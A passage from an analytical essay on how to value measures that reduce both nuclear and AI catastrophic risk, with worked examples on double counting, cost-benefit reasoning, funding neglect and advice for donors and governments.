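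Comparisons between countries are less clear. The Global Health Security Index of 2019 rated the United States and Britain the best prepared countries in the world, and both then had many deaths from COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, once they allowed for older populations and unreported cases. The United States remained a striking exception. Preparation seems to help on average, but leaders of a well-prepared country may not use the capacity it has.

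For nuclear and AI risk, this evidence favours leaving launch policy and AI standards with specialists and making a small central team responsible for shared exercises, communications and contact lists. The team would need staff whom ministers could not reassign whenever a hurricane or a trade dispute dominated the news. In the United States, Congress could start by setting a date for the missing annex, which would also determine when the exercise is due.

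## How to value a measure that reduces two risks

Funders need to know how much risk a measure such as a hotline, a food trial or a new emergency office would remove. If a measure reduces both nuclear and AI risk, adding the two estimated benefits often overstates the total, because some catastrophes fall under both risks and are counted twice.

### Four possible futures

An analyst can avoid counting anything twice by dividing the future into possibilities that do not overlap. After choosing a period, such as the next 30 years, the analyst would take these steps:

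1. Split the period's possible outcomes into four: a nuclear catastrophe only, an AI catastrophe only, both through a shared pathway, and neither.
2. Estimate how much the measure changes the chance of each.
3. Multiply each change by the harm that the catastrophe would do.
4. Add the results and divide by the cost.

As an invented example, suppose that ending launch on warning would prevent one in five AI-triggered nuclear wars and one in 20 other nuclear wars.

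| Future | Chance without the measure | Chance with it | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe only | 4% | 3.8% | −0.2 |
| AI catastrophe only | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Nuclear war triggered by AI | 1% | 0.8% | −0.2 |
| Neither | 90% | 90.4% | +0.4 |

The measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.4 points. If it cost $200 million, that would be 0.02 points per $10 million. As a formula, the value per dollar is:

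(*h*ₙ × *d*ₙ + *h*ₐ × *d*ₐ + *h*ₛ × *d*ₛ) ÷ cost

Here *d* is the fall in the chance of a catastrophe and *h* is the harm it would do. The subscripts stand for nuclear only, AI only and shared.

In the third step, a nuclear war triggered by AI should normally have the same weight as any other nuclear war, because it kills people in the same way. If an analyst considered permanent loss of control over AI five times as bad as nuclear war, and applied that weight to every catastrophe involving AI, the 0.2 points from the shared pathway would wrongly count as 1.0.

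The table leaves out futures in which both catastrophes happen for unrelated reasons. If the 4 and 5 per cent risks were independent, this would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time. That is small compared with a total risk of 10 per cent, but as large as either change in the table, so a real estimate should include a separate row for it.

The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) use a similar method in *Averting Catastrophes* to analyse a policy against nuclear terrorism that would also prevent some bioterrorism. They split each type of attack into the part the policy would prevent and the part it would not, then treat the two preventable parts as a single catastrophe. In the example above, that catastrophe would have a 0.4 per cent chance of happening, which the measure would eliminate.

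### Two correct analyses with a wrong total

A nuclear analyst studying the same future would report a 5 per cent risk, with 4 per cent from nuclear-only catastrophes and 1 per cent from AI-triggered war. An AI analyst would report 6 per cent, with 5 per cent from other AI catastrophes and the same 1 per cent from AI-triggered war. Both would be right, but because both count AI-triggered war, their figures add up to 11 per cent, while the chance of any catastrophe is 10 per cent.

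The error is proportionally larger for the measure's benefits. The nuclear analyst would credit it with 0.4 points and the AI analyst with 0.2, which makes 0.6. To correct the total, someone has to subtract the part that both counted:

nuclear reduction + AI reduction − shared reduction = 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4

Double counting inflates the total risk by 10 per cent but the measure's benefit by 50 per cent, because half of the measure's effect is on the shared pathway. It would double the estimated benefit of a firebreak that prevented only AI-triggered nuclear wars. The estimate for backup radios would need no correction if they saved some people after a nuclear war and others after an AI attack on the power grid.

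Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses can be added even when their causes are connected, as long as no loss is counted twice. But one disaster can make another worse, so the analyst cannot use figures from studies of each risk alone without adjusting them. For example, an estimate of deaths from a long blackout in peacetime would be too low for a blackout during a nuclear war.

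The same mistake is possible within AI risk. Terrorists who used AI to wreck a power grid would cause both a misuse catastrophe and an infrastructure failure, so adding separate estimates for the two would count that attack twice.

### Other errors in the total

People saved from one catastrophe may die in the other. The table assumes that every future spared a nuclear war has no catastrophe, but some of these futures would have an AI catastrophe that the war would have prevented, perhaps by destroying the factories that make AI chips. AI catastrophes occur in 5 of every 95 futures without a nuclear catastrophe. If they were equally common in the futures that the measure spared a nuclear war, its benefit would fall from 0.4 to about 0.38 points.

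This correction is small because both risks are low. It becomes important when they are high, as Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, show with two dangers that humanity has a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 to 9 per cent does more good than raising the 40 to 80, because humanity has to survive both:

0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%, but 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%

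In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when each risk is below 10 per cent. If the chance of surviving one risk were 90 per cent and the chance of surviving the other were 99 per cent, a small increase in the first would be worth only 10 per cent more than the same increase in the second.

People find such problems hard. In the paper's first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of asking them to judge projects one at a time.

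A second danger can also make it more valuable to prevent the first. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a catastrophe would halve what people can consume, and society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. If a second catastrophe of the same size were also coming, society would give up 40 per cent to avert just one of them, because losses hurt more when people are already poor. The philosopher David Thorstad argues the opposite about dangers that could end humanity, saying that claims of high existential risk weaken the case for reducing it, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). Both can be right, because the value of preventing the first catastrophe depends on whether the second would kill the people saved or only impoverish them. Preparing to feed people after a nuclear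 war is worth less if AI is likely to kill them soon afterwards, but more if AI is likely to disrupt the trade they depend on.

Analysts may also count side benefits only for measures described as dual-purpose. Research that makes AI models more reliable is an AI safety measure, but it could prevent some false alarms in early-warning systems and so reduce nuclear risk too. To compare measures fairly, analysts would need to check each one for effects on both risks, even if its supporters mention only one.

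Shared funding creates another kind of double counting. Suppose a nuclear charity and an AI charity each pay half of the $200 million in the example, and each reports that it removed 0.4 points of risk for $100 million. Together they would report 0.8 points, twice the true figure. Each might be right that the project would have failed without its money, but adding the two claims would still be wrong. If either charity would have paid the full cost alone, the other's contribution only freed $100 million for different work, and the value of that contribution depends on how the freed money was used.

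The last error is to ignore an increase in one of the risks. Suppose a new AI inspectorate lowers AI risk by 0.03 points but hires so many of the IAEA's nuclear inspectors that nuclear risk rises by 0.01 points. An AI funder might record a gain of 0.03 points, but the net gain is only 0.02 if both catastrophes are equally harmful. If a nuclear catastrophe were more than three times as harmful as an AI one, the inspectorate would do more harm than good.

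### Testing a dual-purpose measure against a specialist

A correct total still has to be compared with what the same money could do elsewhere. In this invented example, D is a dual-purpose measure whose two benefits do not overlap, and S is a specialist AI measure. The figures show the percentage-point fall in risk per $10 million.

| Measure | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Total if harms are equal | Total if an AI catastrophe counts five times as much |
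|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| S | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

D is better if the two catastrophes are equally harmful, but S is better if an AI catastrophe is five times as bad. To find where they tie, let *r* be the harm of an AI catastrophe divided by the harm of a nuclear one:

0.02 + 0.01*r* = 0.025*r*

0.02 = 0.015*r*

*r* ≈ 1.33

S is therefore more valuable if an AI catastrophe is more than a third worse than a nuclear one. In general, the two measures are equally valuable when an AI catastrophe is N times as bad as a nuclear one, where N is D's reduction in nuclear risk divided by the difference between the two measures' reductions in AI risk. If D reduced AI risk as much as S did, D would be more valuable however bad an AI catastrophe was.

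D also has to be better than the best measure focused on nuclear risk. If that measure cut nuclear risk by 0.03 points per $10 million, D would be better than it only when *r* was above 1, and would be the best of the three measures only when *r* was between 1 and 1.33. A measure that does fairly well on both risks can easily be worse than a measure focused on one of them.

The comparison changes again if D's benefits overlap. If all the AI catastrophes it prevented were AI-triggered nuclear wars, already included in the 0.02, its total would be 0.02 and S would be better even if the harms were equal. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch reduce AI risk mostly by preventing such wars, so they should be judged almost entirely as nuclear measures.

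### How much worse an AI catastrophe would be

The value of *r* depends on what kind of AI catastrophe the measure prevents and on what the analyst counts as harm. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe killed everyone, about 8 billion, *r* would be 1.6, counting only deaths. S would then be slightly more valuable than D, at 0.04 compared with 0.036. If the AI catastrophe were a long blackout that killed 100 million, *r* would be 0.02 and D would be much more valuable than S.

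People who care most about humanity's long-term future get much higher values of *r*. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5 per cent, and the chance of a nuclear war that permanently destroyed humanity's potential at about 0.1 per cent. Both estimates appear in Shulman and Thornley's chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would cause this permanent loss, so *r* would be 50 if only permanent loss counted and an AI catastrophe always caused it. With the same assumption about AI, the two sets of judgments in the resilient-food model by Denkenberger and colleagues would give about 2.4 and 14.

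All of these values except the one for the blackout are above 1.33, so S usually wins in this example. But the effects are invented, and a less effective specialist might not win. Ord also warned readers not to treat his figures as precise. He said their purpose is to show "the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

Shulman and Thornley conclude from the gap between 5 and 0.1 per cent that measures against nuclear war are a good way to save people alive now, but a less good way to prevent permanent loss. A government concerned mainly with the distant future would probably move some money from nuclear measures to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. However, Shulman and Thornley add that even a war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to other dangers.

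### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it values only the lives of people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and reason as follows:

1. Combine the risks. They take Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 per cent.
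2. Convert to a decade. A constant risk that reaches 17 per cent in a century is about 1.85 per cent per decade.
3. Estimate the effect of spending. They list measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 points.
4. Count lives. A cut of 0.1 points would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
5. Convert to money. American agencies value measures that save lives by how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Reducing this by 7 per cent a year, because the benefit comes at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

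The benefit is therefore larger than the cost, even on cautious assumptions. With the paper's preferred estimate, a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit would be more than five times the cost.

This method counts an AI-triggered nuclear war only once, because it measures whether any catastrophe happens. For example, the chapter lists keeping AI out of nuclear command among its recommended nuclear measures and gives it no extra credit for also reducing AI risk.

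However, a single total can hide weak measures among strong ones. The chapter's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion each is for nuclear and AI risk. If cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, nuclear measures costing $10 billion would repay that cost by cutting the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. The pandemic measures would need a cut of about 0.046 percentage points, 30 times as much. The nuclear and AI measures can therefore justify their cost with a much smaller reduction in risk, but the chapter's estimate for the whole package does not show whether they would achieve it.

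The 0.1-point figure is also a judgment, not a measurement. The argument for it is that, across many imagined worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. This claim is plausible but hard to test.

The three risks in the first step also differ somewhat in kind. Ord's AI figure covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which need not involve mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss of human influence in which people survive and may even prosper. Such a catastrophe would be terrible, but it would not kill 5 billion people, so it does not belong in a calculation of lives saved. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, which depends heavily on the disputed estimates of soot.

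Shulman and Thornley also explain why a measure is worth less when others already reduce the same risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's potential, making the total risk 1 per cent. One measure would halve the first chance and another would halve the second. Either alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but after one is in place the other would reduce it by only 0.25.

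The same would happen if a firebreak and an end to launch on warning each halved the chance that an AI false alarm led to war. In the worked example, the two together would cut the 1 per cent chance of AI-triggered war by 0.75 percentage points, not by the full point that adding their separate effects would suggest. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) makes a similar point about mask rules and travel limits, whose effects often overlap when governments combine them. It advises policymakers to judge each measure alongside those already in force rather than rely on a fixed ranking.

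Very large projects affect one another's value even if they address unrelated dangers. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, society would give up at most 40 per cent of its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and at most 60 per cent to avert both. If averting each cost 35 per cent, society should avert only one, because paying for the first would make a further sacrifice too painful. This matters little for a $10 million grant, or even for $400 billion spent over a decade, which is a small share of American output.

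### When the uncertainties are related

Shulman and Thornley assume that the three risks are independent, but say that plausible links between them would not reduce the total risk much. If no two of the catastrophes ever happened in the same future, the total would be 18 per cent. If the other two happened only in futures with an AI catastrophe, it would be 10 per cent.

Suppose the coming decades are equally likely to be calm or tense, and that tension between great powers raises both nuclear and AI risk.

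| Period | Nuclear risk | AI risk | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Tense | 8% | 10% | 17.2% |
| Average | 5% | 6% | 10.6% |

If the average risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10.7 per cent. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating such dangers as nearly independent. This assumption barely changes the total here, but it would lead an analyst to undervalue a measure that eases tension.

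If US–China talks lowered the chance of a tense period by one percentage point, they would cut nuclear risk by 0.06 points and AI risk by 0.08. The sum is 0.14 points, slightly more than the 0.13-point fall in the chance of any catastrophe. Adding the two benefits is nearly right here because most of the catastrophes prevented would not have happened together. An analyst who left tension out of the model might credit the talks with reducing only one of the risks.

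A more serious error arises when a measure works best against the least harmful catastrophes. Suppose an analyst thinks an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be a recoverable disaster, as bad as a nuclear war, or a permanent loss of control nine times as bad. The average weight is then five, as in the last column of the comparison between D and S. But if D cuts AI risk by 0.02 points in the recoverable case and does nothing in the permanent one, its average AI benefit is still 0.01. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.05. The correct figure is:

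0.5 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 9 × 0 = 0.01

D's total therefore falls from 0.07 to 0.03. S's total would stay at 0.125 if S worked equally well in both cases. Resilient food has the same weakness as D, since it would help very little against permanent AI control.

Some uncertainties affect several risks at once, such as the chance that civilisation recovers from a collapse. A reader gave this example in a discussion of how to model catastrophic risks, arguing that many uncertainties are shared, after Jonas had said that uncertainties about different dangers will often be unrelated. The chance of recovery strongly affects *r* for someone who counts only permanent loss. For them, *r* would be 1 if civilisation never recovered from a nuclear war, and 50 if it recovered 49 times out of 50.

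If these two cases are equally likely, the harms have to be averaged before they are compared. If an AI catastrophe does 1 unit of harm, a nuclear war does either 1 or 0.02, which averages 0.51, so *r* is only about 2. Averaging the two values of *r* instead would wrongly give 25.5. S still beats D when *r* is 2, but a specialist that needs *r* to be above 10 does not.

Finally, a dual-purpose measure's two benefits may depend on the same assumption. Suppose D has a 50 per cent chance of achieving each benefit, and each would be twice the figure in the table if achieved. The chance that D achieved nothing would be 25 per cent if the two outcomes were independent, but 50 per cent if both depended on whether Beijing kept a promise. D's average benefit would be the same in both cases. In the second case, splitting the money between two unrelated specialist measures might be safer, even if their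 average benefit were slightly lower.

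## Does serving both causes earn priority?

None of the eight measures has a large and well-documented effect on both nuclear and AI risk. The ratings below are judgments, because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Measure | Route to both benefits | Effect on nuclear risk | Effect on AI risk | Strength of evidence | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to automate retaliation | Blocks a shared pathway | Small today, larger if a state would otherwise build an AI version | Small, and mostly the same wars | Good on how Perimeter works, weak on wars avoided | Leaders who doubt they could retaliate may fire early |
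| Pledges to keep humans in control | Blocks a shared pathway | Small, or moderate if they cover the information leaders receive | Mostly the same wars, plus a precedent | Weak, because nobody checks compliance | A hurried human approval gives false confidence |
| Ending launch on warning | Blocks a shared pathway | Moderate, possibly large | Moderate, and almost entirely the same wars | Moderate, from real false alarms and risk models | Rivals race to restore readiness in a crisis |
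| Crisis hotlines | Reuses tools and skills | Small to moderate | Small to moderate, if someone answers | Weak and mixed | An intruder or a dishonest government sends false messages |
| US–China dialogues | Lowers great-power hostility | Uncertain, possibly large | Uncertain, possibly large | Weak on results, better on how ideas spread | Talks become a substitute for action |
| Nuclear verification methods for AI | Reuses tools and skills | Small and delayed | Large if governments agree on a useful limit | Strong for nuclear inspections, weak for AI | AI work draws inspectors away from nuclear sites |
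| Resilient food and backups | Limits damage | Large if nuclear winter is severe | Moderate after a blackout, almost none under lasting AI control | Moderate on production, weak on soot | Leaders fear war less |
| All-hazards institutions | Limits damage | Small to moderate | Small to moderate | Mixed, mostly from COVID-19 | Routine disasters crowd out specialist work |

Nearly every AI catastrophe that the three nuclear launch measures would prevent is a nuclear war, so their AI benefit is real but adds little to their total benefit. Ending launch on warning is probably the most valuable of the three, because it protects against false alarms whatever their cause.

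Hotlines and verification use similar methods in the nuclear and AI fields, but their benefits and many of their costs are largely separate. Chip inspections don't verify warheads, and a hotline for AI incidents needs its own engineers. Nuclear experience can make the AI project cheaper or better designed, but each project still needs its own funding.

Resilient food and all-hazards offices limit the damage from a catastrophe, and a single purchase of this kind can serve both causes. For example, the same radio works after a nuclear war or an AI-caused blackout. US–China dialogues could reduce the widest range of dangers, but there is little evidence that they do.

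### Protection against a wrong estimate

A dual-purpose measure can still be worthwhile if its supporters have misjudged one of the risks. For example, food reserves would still be useful after a nuclear war even if AI proved much less dangerous than they feared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to disagreements about AI itself. Some experts see AI as a powerful but manageable technology, while others expect systems that people may be unable to control. The Federation recommends policies that would help in either case, including better plans for communicating in a crisis.

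But a donor can get similar protection by splitting the money between two specialist projects. Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that $10 million spent on a dual-purpose measure cuts nuclear risk by 0.02 percentage points and AI risk by 0.01. The best specialists would cut nuclear risk by 0.03 or AI risk by 0.025. If the two catastrophes are equally harmful and each measure's effect shrinks in proportion to the risk, the options compare as follows:

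| | Dual-purpose measure | Half to each specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are right | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| AI risk is a tenth of the estimate | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Nuclear risk is a tenth of the estimate | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Neither the dual-purpose measure nor the split is the safer choice in general, because the measure does better if the donor has overestimated AI risk and the split does better if they have overestimated nuclear risk.

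Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors, recommends a strategy it calls robust diversification. Donors following it would combine projects so that bad news for one tends to be good news for another, and would favour projects that work even under pessimistic assumptions.

US–China talks and resilient food make a good pair by this standard. Talks help most if the two governments are willing to cooperate, and resilient food helps most if cooperation fails and war follows. This is a reason to support a varied set of projects, but not a reason to favor a single project because it has two aims.

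### Why Founders Pledge favours right-of-boom work

The second part of robust diversification leads Founders Pledge to right-of-boom work, which limits damage after the first nuclear explosion. Founders Pledge's main reason is that large nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small ones. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people, so 100 such bombs might kill 7 to 14 million. In their famine study, Xia and colleagues instead estimated 27 million direct deaths and about 255 million people without food. Stopping a war after two explosions could therefore save far more people than preventing those two explosions would.

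Donors have mostly ignored this work. Founders Pledge searched a database of peace and security grants and found that right-of-boom projects received at most one-thirtieth of the money for nuclear issues. Total nuclear philanthropy was then about $30 million a year, so that share would be at most about $1 million. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Founders Pledge that people on the left avoid the subject because they worry that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new weapons, while people on the right worry about looking like Dr. Strangelove.

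If donors avoid a subject for reasons unrelated to its value, good projects are more likely to go unfunded. But some donors may avoid this one because they think a nuclear war would be impossible to control, or that preparing for one makes it more likely. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows whether escalation can be controlled, and that accidents can start a war however much leaders fear one. It accepts that the worry about preparation is reasonable and wants researchers to study it.

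The guide lists hotlines and emergency food as right-of-boom work, so this argument strengthens the case for two of the eight measures. However, the argument is weaker for AI, because backups would help after an attack on power grids but not after a permanent loss of control. A donor who wants to prepare for the worst AI outcomes has to fund mainly prevention.

### Neglect between two fields

Work that falls between two fields can go unfunded because funders in each field expect those in the other to pay. For example, a nuclear foundation may see an AI incident line as a technology project, while an AI foundation may see it as diplomacy.

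*Philanthropy and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Thomson and Ingram, 2022) described how such a gap might arise. Thomson and Ingram both worked at the European Leadership Network, a group of security policy practitioners. They suggested that donors concerned with the distant future may see nuclear risk as a job for governments, a crowded field, or a danger humanity would survive. Nuclear specialists may see these donors as poorly informed and too easily swayed by intellectual fashion. Thomson and Ingram presented these views as caricatures, so they are weak evidence of what either group believes. A reader also pointed out that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors concerned with the distant future, already had a nuclear programme.

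Figures on spending are more useful. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. Founders Pledge raises money for this work, so it has an incentive to show that more is needed. But even several times the estimate would be small compared with the stakes.

Some of the eight measures are more neglected than others. Presidents, the US Congress and the UN General Assembly have all addressed human control of nuclear launch, so another campaign for a pledge on it would add less than a test of whether human checks catch false alarms. Some projects lack money because they are unlikely to work. A donor can ask whether a project would go ahead without the grant, and whether nuclear and AI specialists each think it would help with their own problem.

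### Political support and money

A measure that addresses two dangers can attract support from people who care about only one of them. Legislators with no interest in arms control might support backup communications because they worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Lima statement suggests that presenting a nuclear issue as an AI issue can also make it easier for governments to agree.

Broad support does not guarantee that anyone will finish the work. A 2022 US law, for example, covers a wide range of dangers, but its emergency annex is apparently still missing. Many supporters who each care a little may put less pressure on an agency than a few who care a great deal. Supporters can reduce this problem by naming one responsible official and setting a deadline.

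Joint projects could also ease competition for money. Nuclear philanthropy fell by about a third, from $47 million a year, when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. If AI donors helped pay for joint projects, nuclear organisations could keep experts they might otherwise lose. This would help overall only if the money did as much good as it would elsewhere in AI safety. Joint funding would also give nuclear organisations a reason to describe their existing work as AI work, whether or not it reduced AI risk.

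### Great-power conflict as a common cause

The most ambitious argument for priority is that donors should work on rivalry between great powers because it makes both dangers worse. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at about one in three over the next 100 years. It also models five ways in which tension between great powers could lead to a catastrophe that permanently harms humanity's future: failed cooperation on other dangers, a technological disaster, nuclear war, lasting totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity vulnerable to a later disaster.

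Most of the risk in the model came from failed cooperation and from new technologies such as AI. If that is right, calmer relations might do more to reduce AI risk than nuclear risk, even if no war would have broken out. But the probabilities are the researchers' own judgments. The model also concerns humanity's long-term future, so a donor who mainly wanted to save people alive today would give nuclear war more weight.

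Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* sets out the case for working on competition between powerful states as a root cause, instead of funding separate projects on each danger. Such competition can raise the risk of war, cause accidents and spread dangerous technologies. But the report says the size of these effects, and sometimes even their direction, is uncertain. The biggest problem it raises is that donors may be unable to change anything, because states have strong reasons to compete.

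Wide reach is valuable only if the project has a reasonable chance of success. A project that would prevent ten times as much harm as another if it succeeded, but is one-twentieth as likely to succeed, is worth half as much. This favours specific tasks, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, over a general effort to improve relations.

### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how to choose between charitable causes, warns against "suspicious convergence." In his example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but he more likely loves opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

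Suppose a donor ranks 100 projects by how much they reduce nuclear risk, and then by how much they reduce AI risk. If the two rankings are unrelated, the chance that the same project comes first in both is 1 in 100. The rankings are probably somewhat related, since calmer relations between countries help with both dangers. That raises the chance, but a project that is very good at reducing nuclear risk, though not the best, can still easily reduce AI risk more than the top nuclear project does.

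Trade-offs make a double win even less likely. Complete nuclear disarmament would end the risk of nuclear war for as long as it lasted, but Founders Pledge warns that states might replace nuclear weapons with biological ones. Britain and France lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear forces grew, so giving up nuclear weapons could revive that interest. AI might make biological weapons easier to develop, in which case disarmament could increase AI misuse. None of the eight measures amounts to complete disarmament.

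Supporters can reasonably reply that a dual-purpose measure does not have to be the best at either task, just as a decathlon champion would lose most events to specialists but still be the best athlete overall. Lewis himself finds it much less surprising for something to be good for two purposes than best for both. But a donor can split funding between the best measure for each risk, so a dual-purpose measure earns priority only if it does more good than that combination.

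Biased people can still be right, and those with experience of a measure may understand its benefits better than outsiders. One test for bias is whether a new concern changes anyone's recommendations. Nuclear experts supported hotlines and an end to launch on warning long before they worried about modern AI. If an organisation adds AI risk to its aims and still recommends the same projects in the same order, it may be justifying decisions it had already made. Donors should be more confident in a measure if people who started out concerned about AI risk chose it independently.

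### When a specialist does more per dollar

Some specialist projects have been very effective. In the early 1990s, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation spent an estimated $5 million to $10 million on work to secure nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The work included a Harvard report that helped shape the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. By 2005 the US government had spent more than $5 billion on the resulting programme, which helped eliminate over 7,500 warheads.

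Founders Pledge gives the two foundations 10 per cent of the credit. That works out at $50 of government spending for every dollar they gave, or about 75 warheads eliminated per million dollars. The 10 per cent is a guess, and this is a famous success picked from many less successful grants. Even so, the project had one clear aim and didn't need a second benefit to justify it.

Dual-purpose measures can compete with specialist projects once the best of those have enough money, because each additional dollar given to them then usually achieves less. Dual-purpose measures can also influence government budgets in the same way. But a donor who is confident that one cause matters most should start with projects designed for that cause.

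### When a dispute in one field spreads to the other

If governments link nuclear and AI issues in a single negotiation, a dispute over one can stop progress on both. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits on its own nuclear arsenal, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. If Washington made an AI agreement conditional on those limits, it could be delayed for many years.

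Unrelated disputes can have the same effect. Thomson and Ingram cite Moscow's postponement of a meeting of the commission that implemented New START as a sign that the war in Ukraine was stalling wider nuclear dialogue. AI has its own disputes. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in an interview where he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

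The objection applies mainly to hotlines, dialogues and verification, which need a foreign partner. Without anyone else's agreement, a government can prepare food supplies, set up an emergency office, refuse to automate retaliation, stop planning to launch on warning, or promise to keep humans in control.

Even where a partner is necessary, governments can share staff and equipment without making one agreement depend on another. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three largest nuclear powers. It could carry warnings about missiles and AI incidents without a deal on arsenal size. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. That habit would be easier to keep if officials could still hold routine calls during a trade dispute.

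### Advice for different decision-makers

A donor who cares only about nuclear war should rank measures by their effect on nuclear risk and use any separate AI benefit as a tie-breaker. Right-of-boom research and an end to launch on warning could still rank highly. A donor who cares only about AI should expect most of the eight measures to rank lower. Verification of AI agreements and talks on dangerous AI models would remain plausible choices, but the donor would have to weigh them against technical safety research.

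Donors who care about both causes should compare each dual-purpose measure with two specialist projects, one for each cause, that together cost the same. The best opportunities may be small additions that neither field would pay for alone, such as bringing AI engineers into a nuclear crisis exercise. Modest grants can matter in such a small field. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund gave ten projects an average of $167,000 each in 2025, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

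Governments have the strongest reason to favour dual-purpose measures, because they are responsible for protecting their citizens from both dangers. They also already employ duty officers, diplomats and emergency planners, who could take on some AI work at little extra cost. But senior officials have limited time, so a measure that adds little to the budget may still be a heavy burden if it needs months of a president's attention. The Federation of American Scientists adds that resilience should not become an excuse for failing to prevent avoidable dangers. It also wants agencies to have enough technical expertise to judge AI companies' claims for themselves.

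Few people understand both nuclear operations and AI, which makes a career between the two fields attractive, but someone who pursues one may learn too little of either to be useful. A safer plan is to become expert in one field and then learn enough of the other to work with its specialists. Someone who already works on nuclear risk but now believes that AI is more dangerous should apply Lewis's test to their own career by asking whether they would choose the same job if they were starting again. If they would not, moving to AI could be right, although a nuclear inspector who leaves may be much harder to replace than a policy analyst.
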